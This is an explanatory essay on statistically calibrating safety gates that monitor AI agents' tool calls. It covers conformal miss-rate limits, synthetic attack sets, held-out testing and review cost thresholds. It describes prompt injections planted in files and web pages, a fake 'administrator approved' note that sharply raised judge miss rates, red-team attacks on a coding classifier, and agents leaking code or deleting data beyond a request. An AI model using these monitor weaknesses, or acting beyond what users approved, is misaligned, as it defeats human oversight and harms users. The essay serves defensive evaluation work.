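### Two worlds with the same log

Two versions of the company could have the same agent and the same log but differ in the only dangerous thing the agent will ever do. In the leak world, it pushes private code to an unknown server, and the gate scores this action 0.8. In the deletion world, it runs a new database command that looks routine but erases customer records, and the gate scores this action 0.2. Neither action appears in the log.

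A threshold of 0.5 catches the leak and misses the deletion. The engineers could train a new scoring model, combine several gates or choose the threshold differently, but any method that uses only the log produces the same gate in both worlds. If that gate allows the database command, its miss rate in the deletion world is 100%. If it stops the command, there is another possible world in which the danger is a different unfamiliar command that the gate allows. The only gate that is safe in all such worlds stops every command that isn't in the log.

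Even that gate fails if a dangerous call can look exactly like an acceptable one, as a push to a public repository does when the gate has no access to the repository's settings. If all dangerous calls look like acceptable ones, a gate that stops 0.5% of acceptable calls also stops 0.5% of dangerous calls, so it misses 99.5% of them. Each percentage point cut from the miss rate then adds one percentage point to the false alarm rate.

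### When safe examples are enough

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this argument. Its detector trains only on in-distribution examples and must then sort a mixture of in-distribution and OOD examples. The proof doesn't depend on why one kind is missing from training, so it also applies to a gate that learns from acceptable calls and must stop dangerous ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) likewise describes the problem as roughly ordinary two-class learning with one class removed from the training data.

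A gate's overall error is (1 − d)f + d × m, where d is the share of calls that are dangerous, f the false alarm rate and m the miss rate. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on safe examples, can bring this error as close as desired to the lowest possible for its family of detectors, given enough examples. The same algorithm must do this in every world under consideration, at a speed that holds for all of them.

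If no possible world is ruled out, detection isn't learnable with any family that offers a real choice of detectors. The proof relies on overlap, meaning that some calls could be either ordinary or dangerous. The detector with the lowest error allows these ambiguous calls when dangerous calls are rare and stops them when dangerous calls are common. The training data contain no information about d, the share of calls that are dangerous, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases. The result requires the family to include detectors with no false alarms and detectors with no misses, which is easy to satisfy with one detector that allows everything and another that stops everything.

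Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues show that detection remains unlearnable if three conditions hold:

- For every input, the family has at least one detector that would reject it.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways its detectors can sort a set of inputs.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the family can accept.

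A finite VC dimension is normally an advantage, because it makes learning possible when examples of both kinds are available. Neural networks generally have one and can also meet the other two conditions.

A large enough network can learn to detect dangerous inputs if there are finitely many possible inputs and the dangerous ones never overlap with the safe ones. Intuitively, the log will eventually contain nearly every acceptable input, so the gate can stop the rest. This would suit an agent that only chooses from fifty fixed operations, but not a coding agent, which can write a practically unlimited variety of commands.

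*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, adds impossibility results for AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank the two kinds of input, without any threshold. So in general, safe examples can't guarantee even that dangerous calls will score higher than acceptable ones. A perfect method of choosing thresholds wouldn't solve this problem.

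Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic. They confirm that detection can be impossible even when in-distribution and OOD examples don't overlap and the learner may collect as many examples as its particular distributions require. But they show that detection becomes possible if every OOD example is more than some known distance τ from every in-distribution example. The gate can then be set to allow a new call only if it lies within τ of a call in the log. This gate never misses a dangerous call, and its false alarms decrease as the log fills up. Detection is also possible if the two kinds of example don't overlap and the probability of one kind changes only gradually from one point to the next.

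They suggest that detectors may work reasonably well in practice because real data often have properties like these. This is plausible for photographs of different objects, but harder to accept for commands. If the gate reads only the command, two pushes that differ only in whether the repository is public are at distance zero. If it also looks up the repository's settings, the distance is positive. So a company can make the assumption more realistic by giving its gate better information, but it still has no dangerous calls from which to determine τ.

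### A limit on how often danger occurs

A clean log does allow the company to limit how often dangerous calls occur. Let p be the chance that a call is dangerous, and assume that calls are independent and p stays the same. The chance that n calls in a row are all acceptable is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the engineers can rule out any value of p that would produce a clean log less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is given by

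(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. The company's 10,000 clean calls give a limit of about 0.03%, or three dangerous calls in 10,000.

This calculation works only if the engineers reviewed an unselected stretch of the agent's work. If they compiled the log by picking out acceptable calls, it would be clean however often the agent misbehaved. The calculation also assumes that they would notice every dangerous call. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.06%. If calls within a session tend to go wrong together, it is safer to count sessions, and 500 clean sessions give a limit of 0.6% of sessions.

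The limit covers only the conditions under which the company collected the log. If nobody planted instructions in the web pages the agent read that month, the log provides no evidence about how often the agent would follow such instructions. It also provides no evidence about how the agent would behave with tools that the company installs later.

3/n limits d, the share of calls that are dangerous, but the gate's miss rate m could still be anything. The share of all calls that are dangerous and get past the gate is d × m. Since m can't exceed 100%, the company can say with 95% confidence that this share will be at most 0.03%, or 30 calls a month if the agent makes 100,000. That may be good enough for an agent that can do little damage, but the company could guarantee the same with the gate switched off.

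To limit the miss rate itself to 1% in this way, the engineers would need 299 dangerous calls and a gate that caught every one. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, they would have to collect about three million calls.

The two rates are easy to confuse when a method is described as controlling "risk". In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) calibrate a gate that releases, withholds or escalates a language model's answers. The gate needs no labels once it is running, but its developers need correct answers to calibrate it. Its guarantee can limit the share of all answers that are both wrong and released, which corresponds to d × m.

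To allow for small samples, Pang and colleagues divide their calibration examples into G batches and add 1/(G + 1) to the observed risk. Suppose the company used this method with each call as its own batch. The observed risk would be zero at every threshold, because the log contains no dangerous calls, and only the correction of 1 in 10,001 would remain. The method would therefore certify a risk of 0.01% for a gate that allows everything. The certificate would be valid, but only because dangerous calls are rare. (It is lower than 0.03% because it is an average over possible logs, not a limit with 95% confidence.)

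### How many violations a certified miss rate needs

The company can calibrate for misses in the same way as for false alarms, but it needs examples of dangerous calls. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, sets out the method for agents. Ray uses the word "violations" for actions that break the gate's policy. With n labelled violations and a target miss rate δ, the engineers sort the violations' scores from lowest to highest and use the score in position k as the threshold, where

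k = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋.

Here k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. The gate blocks anything that scores at or above the threshold, so a new violation gets through only if its score is among the k lowest of all n + 1 violations. The chance of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ.

If (n + 1)δ is less than one, k is zero, so there is no score to use as a threshold and the company can meet the target only by blocking everything. To avoid this, it needs at least 1/δ − 1 labelled violations. With none, it must block everything to meet any target below 100%. With 52, the number of real overeager actions Anthropic had, it can't certify a miss rate below 1/53, or about 1.9%, without blocking everything.

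| Target δ | Violations needed for a single action | Violations needed for an episode of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1,999 |
| 5% | 19 | 3,999 |
| 1% | 99 | 19,999 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 199,999 |

The values in the last column are much larger because the target applies to the chance that any violation gets through during an episode. Ray divides δ by the number of steps, in case every step is a violation. The company can avoid this division by calibrating on whole unsafe episodes, using the lowest score among the violations in each. It then needs only 19 unsafe episodes for a 5% target, but they must be exchangeable with future unsafe episodes.

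These are the minimum numbers of violations needed to set a threshold, and the resulting gate may be useless. With 52 violations and a 1.9% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 52 scores. If one of those violations was scored as harmless, the gate will also stop most ordinary work.

Ray tested the method with 23 language models as judges on instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them acceptable and 35 written by attackers. Only half of the attackers' instructions were available for calibration in each round, fewer than the 19 that a 5% target requires, so all 23 judges had to block everything at that target. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' instructions but blocked 78% of the acceptable ones. On a smaller set of 60 tool calls that Ray put together, a different model with the same 10% target missed 6.4% of the violations. It blocked only 3% of the acceptable calls,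 even with a low threshold, because it separated the two kinds of call almost perfectly.

The certified miss rate, like the conformal limit on false alarms, is an average over possible samples of violations. If the company has 99 violations and sets the threshold at their lowest score, the average miss rate is 1%. But there is a 37% chance that its particular gate has a true miss rate above 1%, and about a 5% chance that the rate is above 3%. With 299 violations and the same rule, the chance that it exceeds 1% falls to 5%. The calculation for clean trials also required 299 trials, but here every trial has to be a violation.

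The old violations must also be exchangeable with new ones, and the gate itself can prevent this. A log collected without a gate doesn't include what the agent does after an action is blocked. Ray gives an example of two agents that behave identically until they are blocked. One then stops safely, while the other may propose a new violation, so no amount of data from ungated runs can distinguish them.

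Ray also found this effect when running an agent under attack, with and without a gate, on 389 pairs of tasks and attacks. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the lenient gate led to almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

### Rules that need no examples

A gate can enforce some rules without a risk score. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule perfectly if every violation happens at a definite step and the gate can detect that step before the action runs. A daily limit on payments to one recipient is such a rule. The gate keeps a running total and blocks any payment that would exceed the limit. From its first day, it will never miss a violation or block a payment the rule permits.

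A gate can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. When the agent makes the payment, it hasn't broken the rule yet, and if the confirmation never arrives, the gate can't undo the payment. The gate also can't perfectly enforce a ban on emailing personal data to outsiders, because a fallible model has to judge what counts as personal data.

The company could therefore guarantee that its agent pushes code only to repositories on an approved list, but it couldn't guarantee in the same way that the agent never pushes confidential code. An exact rule also covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of. If an approved repository becomes public, the gate will still let the agent push confidential code to it.

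### Assuming a limit on the shift

Some guarantees allow new cases to differ from old ones, provided that the difference stays within a stated limit. Ray's version concerns an attacker who can change the text that the gate reads, for example by adding a certain number of words to a tool's output, but can't change the action itself:

chance of an unsafe episode ≤ δ + H × η

Here δ is the certified rate without an attacker, H is the number of steps, and η is the largest increase in the miss rate that the attacker can cause at any threshold. Suppose δ is 10% and η is four percentage points. The limit rises to 14% for a single action and 90% for an episode of 20 steps. At 23 steps or more, it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

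The company can compensate by calibrating more strictly. To keep the limit at 10% for a single action, it would calibrate for a miss rate of 6%, which requires at least 16 labelled violations instead of nine. This works only if η is smaller than δ/H. Otherwise the gate has to block everything.

η is hard to determine at launch. Testing gives only a lower limit, because an attacker may find a more effective wording than the testers did. Ray added a short note to each violation claiming that an administrator had already approved it. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested. If a company had assumed an increase of four points for one of those judges, its estimate would have been far too low, and it would have had no reason to suspect this until somebody tried that note.

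The gate's design can rule out some changes. Anthropic's classifier never receives tool outputs, so an attacker who controls only a web page can't add text to the classifier's input, and η is zero for that route. But the web page can still lead the agent to propose a different action, which the formula doesn't cover.

A similar limit applies to false alarms. If the company assumes that no group's share of acceptable calls will rise by more than ε, its false alarm rate will be at most α + ε. It can estimate ε by comparing different months' work, but an unusual month may still exceed the estimate. In the jailbreak experiments, MTK would have needed an ε of at least 7 to 22 percentage points, depending on the chat model, and no one could have learned that from the Dolly prompts alone.

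Without labelled violations, the company can't estimate how often the gate misses one, so δ for misses is 100% unless the gate blocks everything. A limit on the shift can't lower it. The company could calibrate on synthetic violations instead, but η would then have to cover the difference between how the gate scores synthetic and real violations, which can't be measured without real ones.

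## How far can synthetic cases replace real ones?

A company with no dangerous calls on record can create synthetic ones to find weaknesses in a gate and set a provisional threshold. Synthetic cases can't establish the gate's miss rate in real use, because they may not resemble real cases closely enough or include each kind as often as it really occurs.

### Training on stand-in outliers

The practice of training on stand-ins goes back to outlier exposure. An image classifier divides its confidence among the classes it knows, and low confidence in all of them suggests an unfamiliar picture. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, strengthened this signal by training classifiers on familiar pictures together with a large, varied collection of unrelated ones. The training minimised

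error on familiar pictures + λ × unevenness of confidence on outliers,

where λ sets how much the outliers count. The classifier therefore learned to spread its confidence evenly over the classes when a picture belonged to none of them.

The test outliers were of kinds absent from training. For a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten kinds, the false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% at the threshold that caught 95% of outliers. For a classifier of film reviews, it fell from 74.9% to 27.3% at the threshold that caught 90%. A company couldn't reproduce these figures at launch, because it would need the test outliers to set those thresholds.

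Artificial outliers were less useful than real, varied pictures for training a classifier to detect outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to pictures, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported that a method using outlier exposure had the best results then known on two standard image benchmarks. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) examined how much detectors can learn from one or a few outlier images. It also reported that outlier exposure may fail when normal data are highly diverse or when anomalies are subtle. Random photographs, for example, did little to help find manufacturing defects. A coding agent presents both difficulties, since its ordinary work is varied and a leak can differ from a routine push only in its destination.

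### Building a synthetic set

The company in the running example could build and use a synthetic set in five steps.

1. List the ways the deployment could change or fail. Changes include a new tool, repository or model. Failures include leaking code, deleting shared work and obeying instructions planted in a file. Each entry becomes a family of cases.
2. Generate dangerous cases for each failure, and harmless cases that look similar. A push to a public repository needs a counterpart that goes to a private one. The engineers also need harmless cases for each change, so that they can measure false alarms on unfamiliar work.
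3. Check labels and realism. Two people label each case without seeing the intended answer. The engineers keep disputed cases as a separate family, because discarding them would remove the ambiguous requests that gates find hardest.
4. Set the threshold on some of the families, using the conformal rule for misses, and count the false alarms it would cause in the company's log.
5. Freeze the gate and test it on families that played no part in the earlier steps. If the engineers then change the gate in response to the results, they need new families for the next test.

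Checking realism means looking for irrelevant differences between dangerous and harmless cases. In an early version of the data for *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the malicious examples were isolated instructions of about 20 words, while the harmless documents had about 120, so a classifier could get almost everything right by measuring length. The researchers fixed this by planting the instructions in the middle of documents, which made the lengths similar. Engineers can look for such flaws by training a simple classifier on length and formatting alone. If it separates the two kinds of case, a trained gate could learn the same shortcut.

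A detector can also rely on writing style as a shortcut. In one experiment in *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reworded 500 banking questions without changing what the customers wanted, and one detector that measures distance from familiar examples rejected nearly all of them. If a company takes its harmless cases from real sessions and has a language model write the dangerous ones, its gate may learn to recognise the model's style instead of the danger.

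### Matching synthetic text to real text

In *SAGE*, Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026) used synthetic text to set the threshold for a gate that decides whether an agent should process a new fact for its long-term memory. They had adjusted this text to resemble the text of a benchmark. The gate filters out redundant memories, not dangerous actions, so a wrong decision may lose a useful fact or waste a call to a language model.

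The gate scores how well existing memories cover a new fact, and skips the fact if the score is above a threshold. Wang and colleagues wanted it to skip the best-covered 20% of facts. The threshold for this would be 0.572 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. But a new deployment has no such conversations, so they tried to find the threshold from synthetic text.

Text written from rigid templates gave a threshold of 0.892, because its facts were too similar. A wide-ranging life story gave 0.443, because its facts were too varied. A diary by one invented person, confined to a narrow subject, came closer. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's writing is, lowered the threshold from 0.587 at 0.5 to 0.572 at 0.7 and 0.543 at 0.9. The calibration used a temperature of 0.7, and the gate then skipped between 15.8% and 17.9% of facts on LoCoMo with five models.

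Wang and colleagues' threshold depends partly on the LoCoMo benchmark, although they describe it as derived from synthetic data alone. Every diary entry was synthetic, but they chose a temperature of 0.7 because its result matched LoCoMo's 0.572. Without that figure, they would have had no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.9, and by their calculation the threshold from 0.9 would skip 31.5% of LoCoMo's facts instead of 20%.

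The company could use this method to make synthetic ordinary calls, because it has a log of 10,000 real ones to match, but it has nothing equivalent for dangerous calls.

### Why a random split overstates performance

Suppose the company has made eight families of dangerous calls with 100 cases in each. The engineers shuffle all 800, then use 600 to set the threshold and the other 200 to test it. For a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 30th lowest of the 600 scores, and the expected miss rate in the test is 30/601, or just under 5%.

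The engineers learn almost nothing about the gate from this test. Shuffling makes the two groups exchangeable, so the miss rate will be near 5% for any scoring method and any synthetic set, however unrealistic, though the false alarm rate at that threshold would still vary. If they instead set the threshold on six families and test it on the other two, the gate might miss 3 of the 100 cases in one family and 31 in the other.

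The engineers can repeat this until they have held out every family once. If a ninth family came from the same process as the first eight, there would be roughly a one in nine chance that the gate did worse on it than on any of the others. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 families, and adding thousands of cases to the existing eight wouldn't help. But real failures don't come from the same process, because the engineers could only write families they had thought of.

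Trained detectors can also do worse on datasets that were not in their training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, using classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to judge whether a prompt was malicious. The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when prompts were split randomly between training and testing. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time from training and tested the classifier on it. The chance of ranking a randomly chosen malicious prompt below a randomly chosen harmless one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

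Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. Datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt also had large gaps, and standard techniques for reducing such shortcuts didn't close those gaps.

Across four language models, random splits overstated the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Pooling scores from differently trained classifiers may account for part of this, but accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points. That range is too wide to correct a random-split result by subtracting a fixed amount. The datasets' official test sets also gave an inflated AUROC, 0.997, because they came from the same sources as the training data.

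*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, likewise warns that random splits can give optimistic results and represent deployment poorly. Holding out whole datasets can also test the threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets, fixes one threshold at a low false alarm rate and checks whether it still works on a dataset left out of training. This test is closer to the company's situation than an AUROC is, because the company has to choose a threshold before the unfamiliar cases arrive.

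### Where the cases come from

Engineers can take a real session and alter it, for example by changing the destination of a push. This tests the gate on a dangerous action among the untidy files and half-finished requests of ordinary work. But the agent didn't choose that action, so the session may lack the steps that would normally precede it, such as a search for a password. The recording also can't show what the agent would have done if the gate had blocked the action.

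A language model can write whole scenarios, including for tools the company hasn't installed yet. This is the easiest way to cover many families and to produce matching harmless cases. But the scenarios may be too clear. Most misses among Anthropic's real cases occurred because the classifier misjudged what the user had agreed to, and a model asked to write a dangerous scenario may make the lack of consent obvious.

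In a simulated environment such as AgentDojo, the agent chooses its own actions in a mock bank, office or travel agency. Its mistakes therefore result from its own choices, and researchers can observe what it does after an action is blocked. These environments are much simpler than a company's systems, and threats are far more common in them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo data in which between 85% and 94% of the targets in tool calls, such as recipients and accounts, came from attacked runs or were otherwise under attack.

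Records borrowed from another deployment can contain real mistakes that nobody at the company would have thought to invent, but they also come with different tools, habits and labelling rules. When Abbasi and colleagues moved detectors from one collection of agent runs to another, the detectors did no better than chance.

Red teams design cases to find a gate's worst failures, so these cases are a poor guide to how often such failures occur. They may also work best against the system the red team practised on. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs optimised its prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7, then tested them on other models. This is a fair test of unseen attacks, but attackers who had practised on those other models might have succeeded more often.

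### Do thresholds work on new tools?

Rahman and colleagues tested thresholds on tools that weren't used to set them. Their gate checks each value in a tool call separately. When an agent pays an invoice, for example, an email may legitimately supply the amount, but hidden text in the email shouldn't change which account is paid. The gate scores each value by how much more it resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. It has a separate threshold for each role, such as target, credential or command.

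For a role with n labelled values and a limit of α, the gate uses the highest threshold that satisfies

(harmful values allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

A value counts as harmful here if untrusted text changed it against the user's wishes. Rahman and colleagues set the thresholds on three of AgentDojo's four tool suites and tested them on the fourth, which had different tools, argument names and surroundings. They held out each suite in turn for each of six language models, which gave 24 conditions. The gate passed a condition if the harmful values it allowed made up no more than 2% of all target values.

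| Method | Conditions passed | Worst rate of harmful values allowed | Harmless values stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One conformal threshold for whole calls | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| Fixed threshold for each role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Conformal threshold for each role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

Setting thresholds by role clearly helped, but the method that passed every condition also stopped 42.2% of harmless values, which would make a coding agent hard to use. The conditions also weren't equally hard to pass. In one set of runs without any defence, only 0.7% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded, so its four conditions were probably easy.

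The 2% limit also doesn't cap the miss rate, because it applies to all target values, including harmless ones. Where attacks are rare, a gate that allowed everything could meet it. The 24 passes are experimental results, and Rahman and colleagues point out that their statistical guarantee doesn't extend to the new suite, because its values aren't exchangeable with the old ones.

Some gates handled new tools better than new kinds of attack. A single fixed threshold missed 10% of harmful target values from a familiar family of attacks and between 21% and 44% from unfamiliar families. The gate with a threshold for each role let none through in this test. Against attacks that left fewer traces in the text, that gate stayed within the limit only after Rahman and colleagues recalibrated it on labelled examples of those attacks, which a company in its cold start wouldn't have. After recalibration,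 it also stopped 84% of harmless values.

### Do they work on new topics?

The main experiments in *SCOPE* show how much depends on the choice of stand-ins. The gate in these experiments decides whether a request falls within a chatbot's service, so it detects unfamiliarity, not danger. Li and colleagues kept five groups of examples apart:

- familiar examples for training the detector
- familiar examples for setting the threshold
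- familiar examples for checking false alarms
- development outliers, for training the detector and choosing which layer of the language model it should read
- held-out outliers, for the final test

The threshold depended only on familiar examples, as it would for a company with a log of acceptable calls.

A simple linear detector rejected all of the outliers when the familiar texts were film reviews and the test outliers were translation texts. It rejected 94% when the service covered travel and the outliers were about banking. It rejected only 40% on average, with wide variation between repetitions, when the familiar texts were newsgroup posts, the development outliers were short questions, and the test outliers were pairs of sentences from another task. When the familiar requests and the outliers were both banking questions but had different purposes, it rejected 4%. That amounts to no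 detection, because it also rejected 6% of a stream that contained no outliers.

The banking result seems to depend on the set-up, since a separate comparison with Llama 2 gave an AUROC of 0.958 on the same questions, against 0.45. Li and colleagues note that the gate's power depends on how well the development outliers represent the outliers it will encounter. For the company's gate, a push to the wrong repository is more like a banking question with a different purpose than like a translation text among film reviews.

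The newsgroup experiment also shows why the company should test the threshold as well as the ranking. A distance-based detector had a higher AUROC than the linear detector (0.84 versus 0.75), yet it rejected almost none of the outliers. The jailbreak detector MTK had failed in the same way.

### Apollo's attacks on auto mode

Anthropic used synthetic attacks to improve auto mode before making it the default. In a two-week exercise, Apollo Research inserted attacks into real coding sessions, so its cases combined altered episodes with red-teaming. The attacks covered data leaks, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and the rules for handling data.

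Apollo then tested the new version of auto mode on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

If the original miss rate on the held-out set was also 12%, the new one would be

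0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%.

The changes would have prevented misses on 6% of the attacks and caused new misses on 1.8%. At the same rates, they would reduce misses only for kinds of attack that auto mode originally missed more than about 4% of the time. For a kind it already caught almost perfectly, the new misses could outnumber the old ones. The company should therefore compare the miss rate for each kind of attack before and after a change to its gate, even if the overall miss rate has improved.

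Testing on the held-out set gives much better evidence than retesting on the shared attacks would have. The result suggests that what the classifier learned applies to new attacks, at least those by the same red team. Anthropic doesn't state the size of either set or how the changes affected false alarms. It warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Real mistakes could be harder to catch, since an agent that misunderstands an ambiguous request may do nothing that looks malicious.

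### When the mix is wrong

The overall miss rate is an average over the families, weighted by how common each one is:

m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Here mᵢ is the miss rate for family i, and wᵢ is that family's share of all dangerous actions. The shares add up to one. Engineers choose the shares in a synthetic set, usually according to which cases are easy to make, whereas the shares in real use depend on the agent, its users and anyone attacking it.

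Suppose the company tests its gate on 1,000 synthetic dangerous calls. Data leaks are easy to generate, so they make up 700 of them. Another 200 are destructive commands, and 100 are actions that go beyond an ambiguous request. Once the gate has run long enough, the company finds that its real dangerous calls have a very different mix. The figures in this example are invented.

| Family | Miss rate | Share of synthetic cases | Share of real cases |
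|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 2% | 70% | 10% |
| Destructive commands | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Actions beyond an ambiguous request | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| All dangerous calls | | 7.4% missed | 27.2% missed |

On the synthetic set, the gate misses 14 leaks, 20 destructive commands and 40 actions beyond the request, or 74 of the 1,000 (7.4%). With the real mix, it misses 0.2% + 3% + 24% = 27.2% of dangerous calls. Its miss rate for each family is the same in both calculations, but the overall miss rate is nearly four times as high with the real mix.

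Published miss rates have the same limitation. Anthropic's 5.7% for synthetic leaks and 17% for real overeager actions describe different families of cases, as do OpenAI's separate catch rates. In the invented example, the engineers could only say before launch that the overall rate would be between 2% and 40%, so they should report the worst family's rate alongside the average.

A gate with one threshold set on the pooled cases can meet its overall target while missing every case in one family. If a family makes up 5% of the synthetic set, the gate can miss all of it and still meet a 5% target. Rahman and colleagues found an example on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks on agents. With a 10% limit on the average over all values, a gate with one threshold allowed harmful changes to only 2.9% of values, but it let through every attacked target value.

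The company can avoid this by calculating a threshold for each family and using the lowest, though this causes more false alarms. It can't apply a different threshold to each family, because the kind of danger an action poses isn't known in advance. Roles are easier to separate, since the gate can identify which value is the recipient before the call runs.

Even with the correct mix, the estimate would be unreliable if real cases were harder than synthetic ones of the same kind. If the gate missed 55% instead of 40% of real actions that went beyond an ambiguous request, its overall miss rate would rise from 27.2% to 36.2%.

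The list may also omit some families. If these made up 10% of the real dangerous calls and the other families kept their relative shares, the 27.2% would change to between 24.5% (if the gate caught all of the unlisted cases) and 34.5% (if it caught none).

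## How cautious should the starting settings be?

A company has to choose its gate's starting settings before it knows the gate's miss rate. But it can usually estimate what a review costs and how much damage an action could do. It can use those two figures to work out how unlikely the damage must be before the action should run without review.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, and C the cost of having a person review the action. If the gate allows the action, the expected loss is p × H. If the gate escalates it and the reviewer decides correctly, the company pays C and avoids the harm. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

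p > C / H.

Suppose a review costs $2 of a developer's time and the harm would cost $5,000. The cutoff for review is then a 2/5,000 chance of harm, or 0.04%. At that risk, reviewers would look at 2,499 harmless actions for every harmful one, and the reviews would break even.

If a harm has not occurred in n trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its probability, p, is below about 3/n. They therefore need about 7,500 trials without harm to show that p is below 0.04%. If the harm would cost $1 million, the cutoff falls to 0.0002% and they need about 1.5 million such trials.

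Gathering enough evidence to drop reviews takes 3H/C trials. If a person reviews every trial, the total cost is 3H, or three times the cost of the harm itself. This comes to $15,000 in the first case and $3 million in the second. Cheaper reviews don't reduce the total, because they also lower the cutoff and so increase the number of trials.

As before, the limit holds only for independent trials under unchanged conditions, and the trials must also involve the same kind of action. The company's log of 10,000 acceptable calls would be long enough for a $5,000 harm if all the calls were of the same kind. But if only 0.8% were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of its customers' agents, the log contains about 80 irreversible calls. Eighty trials without a harmful call can't rule out a risk of 3.7%, so they justify skipping a $2 review only if the harm would cost less than about $54.

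A 95% limit is deliberately pessimistic, and a company could use its best estimate of p instead. If the engineers thought every value of p equally likely before the first trial, their estimate after n clean trials would be 1/(n + 2). About 2,500 trials would then be enough for the $5,000 harm, a third as many as the 95% limit requires. But the engineers can't justify that starting assumption from the log, and for severe harms the company may prefer to gather the extra evidence.

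Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch only a share r of harmful actions, the cutoff rises to C/(rH), which is 0.08% for a reviewer who catches half. It rises because the review is worth less, even though the action is no safer.

Suppose wrongly blocking an action costs the company $20 in lost work, and a reliable reviewer can check the action for $2. Blocking it outright is then cheaper than review only if the action is more than 90% likely to be harmful. A new gate has little basis for an estimate that high, so it should usually escalate unfamiliar actions instead of blocking them when a reviewer is available.

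### Different actions need different defaults

The same agent can take actions with very different values of H. The costs in this table are invented, and each review again costs $2.

| Action | Cost if it goes wrong | Review if the risk exceeds | Clean trials needed to stop reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | $50 | 4% | 75 |
| Restarting a test server that ten developers share | $500 | 0.4% | 750 |
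| Deleting customer records that have a recent backup | $5,000 | 0.04% | 7,500 |
| Deleting customer records and their only backup | $1 million | 0.0002% | 1.5 million |

Reversibility matters because when a company can undo an action, the loss is limited to the repair and any damage in the meantime. Reach matters because a mistake on a shared server wastes ten people's time instead of one person's. The value at stake sets the upper limit on the loss. The same deletion command could belong in any of the four rows, so the default should depend on what the command would affect.

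The rule treats one loss of $1 million the same as 200 losses of $5,000. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $1 million should use a higher figure for H.

People don't always know in advance whether an action is reversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. This achieved what the user had asked for, but the user hadn't explicitly approved it and the agent couldn't reverse it. The other customer lost their place, even though removing an entry from a list may look like a small edit.

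### What CISA and the NSA advise

Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries have published joint guidance on adopting agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Among the six, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced the guidance on 30 April, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued a bulletin about it the next day.

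For a first deployment, the agencies advise starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Before automating a task, an organisation should consider whether it could simplify or drop the task instead. It should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access. It should expand the agent's access and independence in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to pull back.

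The agencies also want organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, much as the cost rule does. They say a person should approve high-impact actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, before they run. System designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself.

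Agents should stop and escalate by default in uncertain situations. Until standards mature, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The guidance contains no error rates, no required number of clean trials and no test for when a phase should end. It is expert advice without experiments to support it. It still gives a company a sensible order to follow, since low-risk tasks have the highest cutoffs and need the fewest trials.

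### Starting restrictions and the gaps they leave
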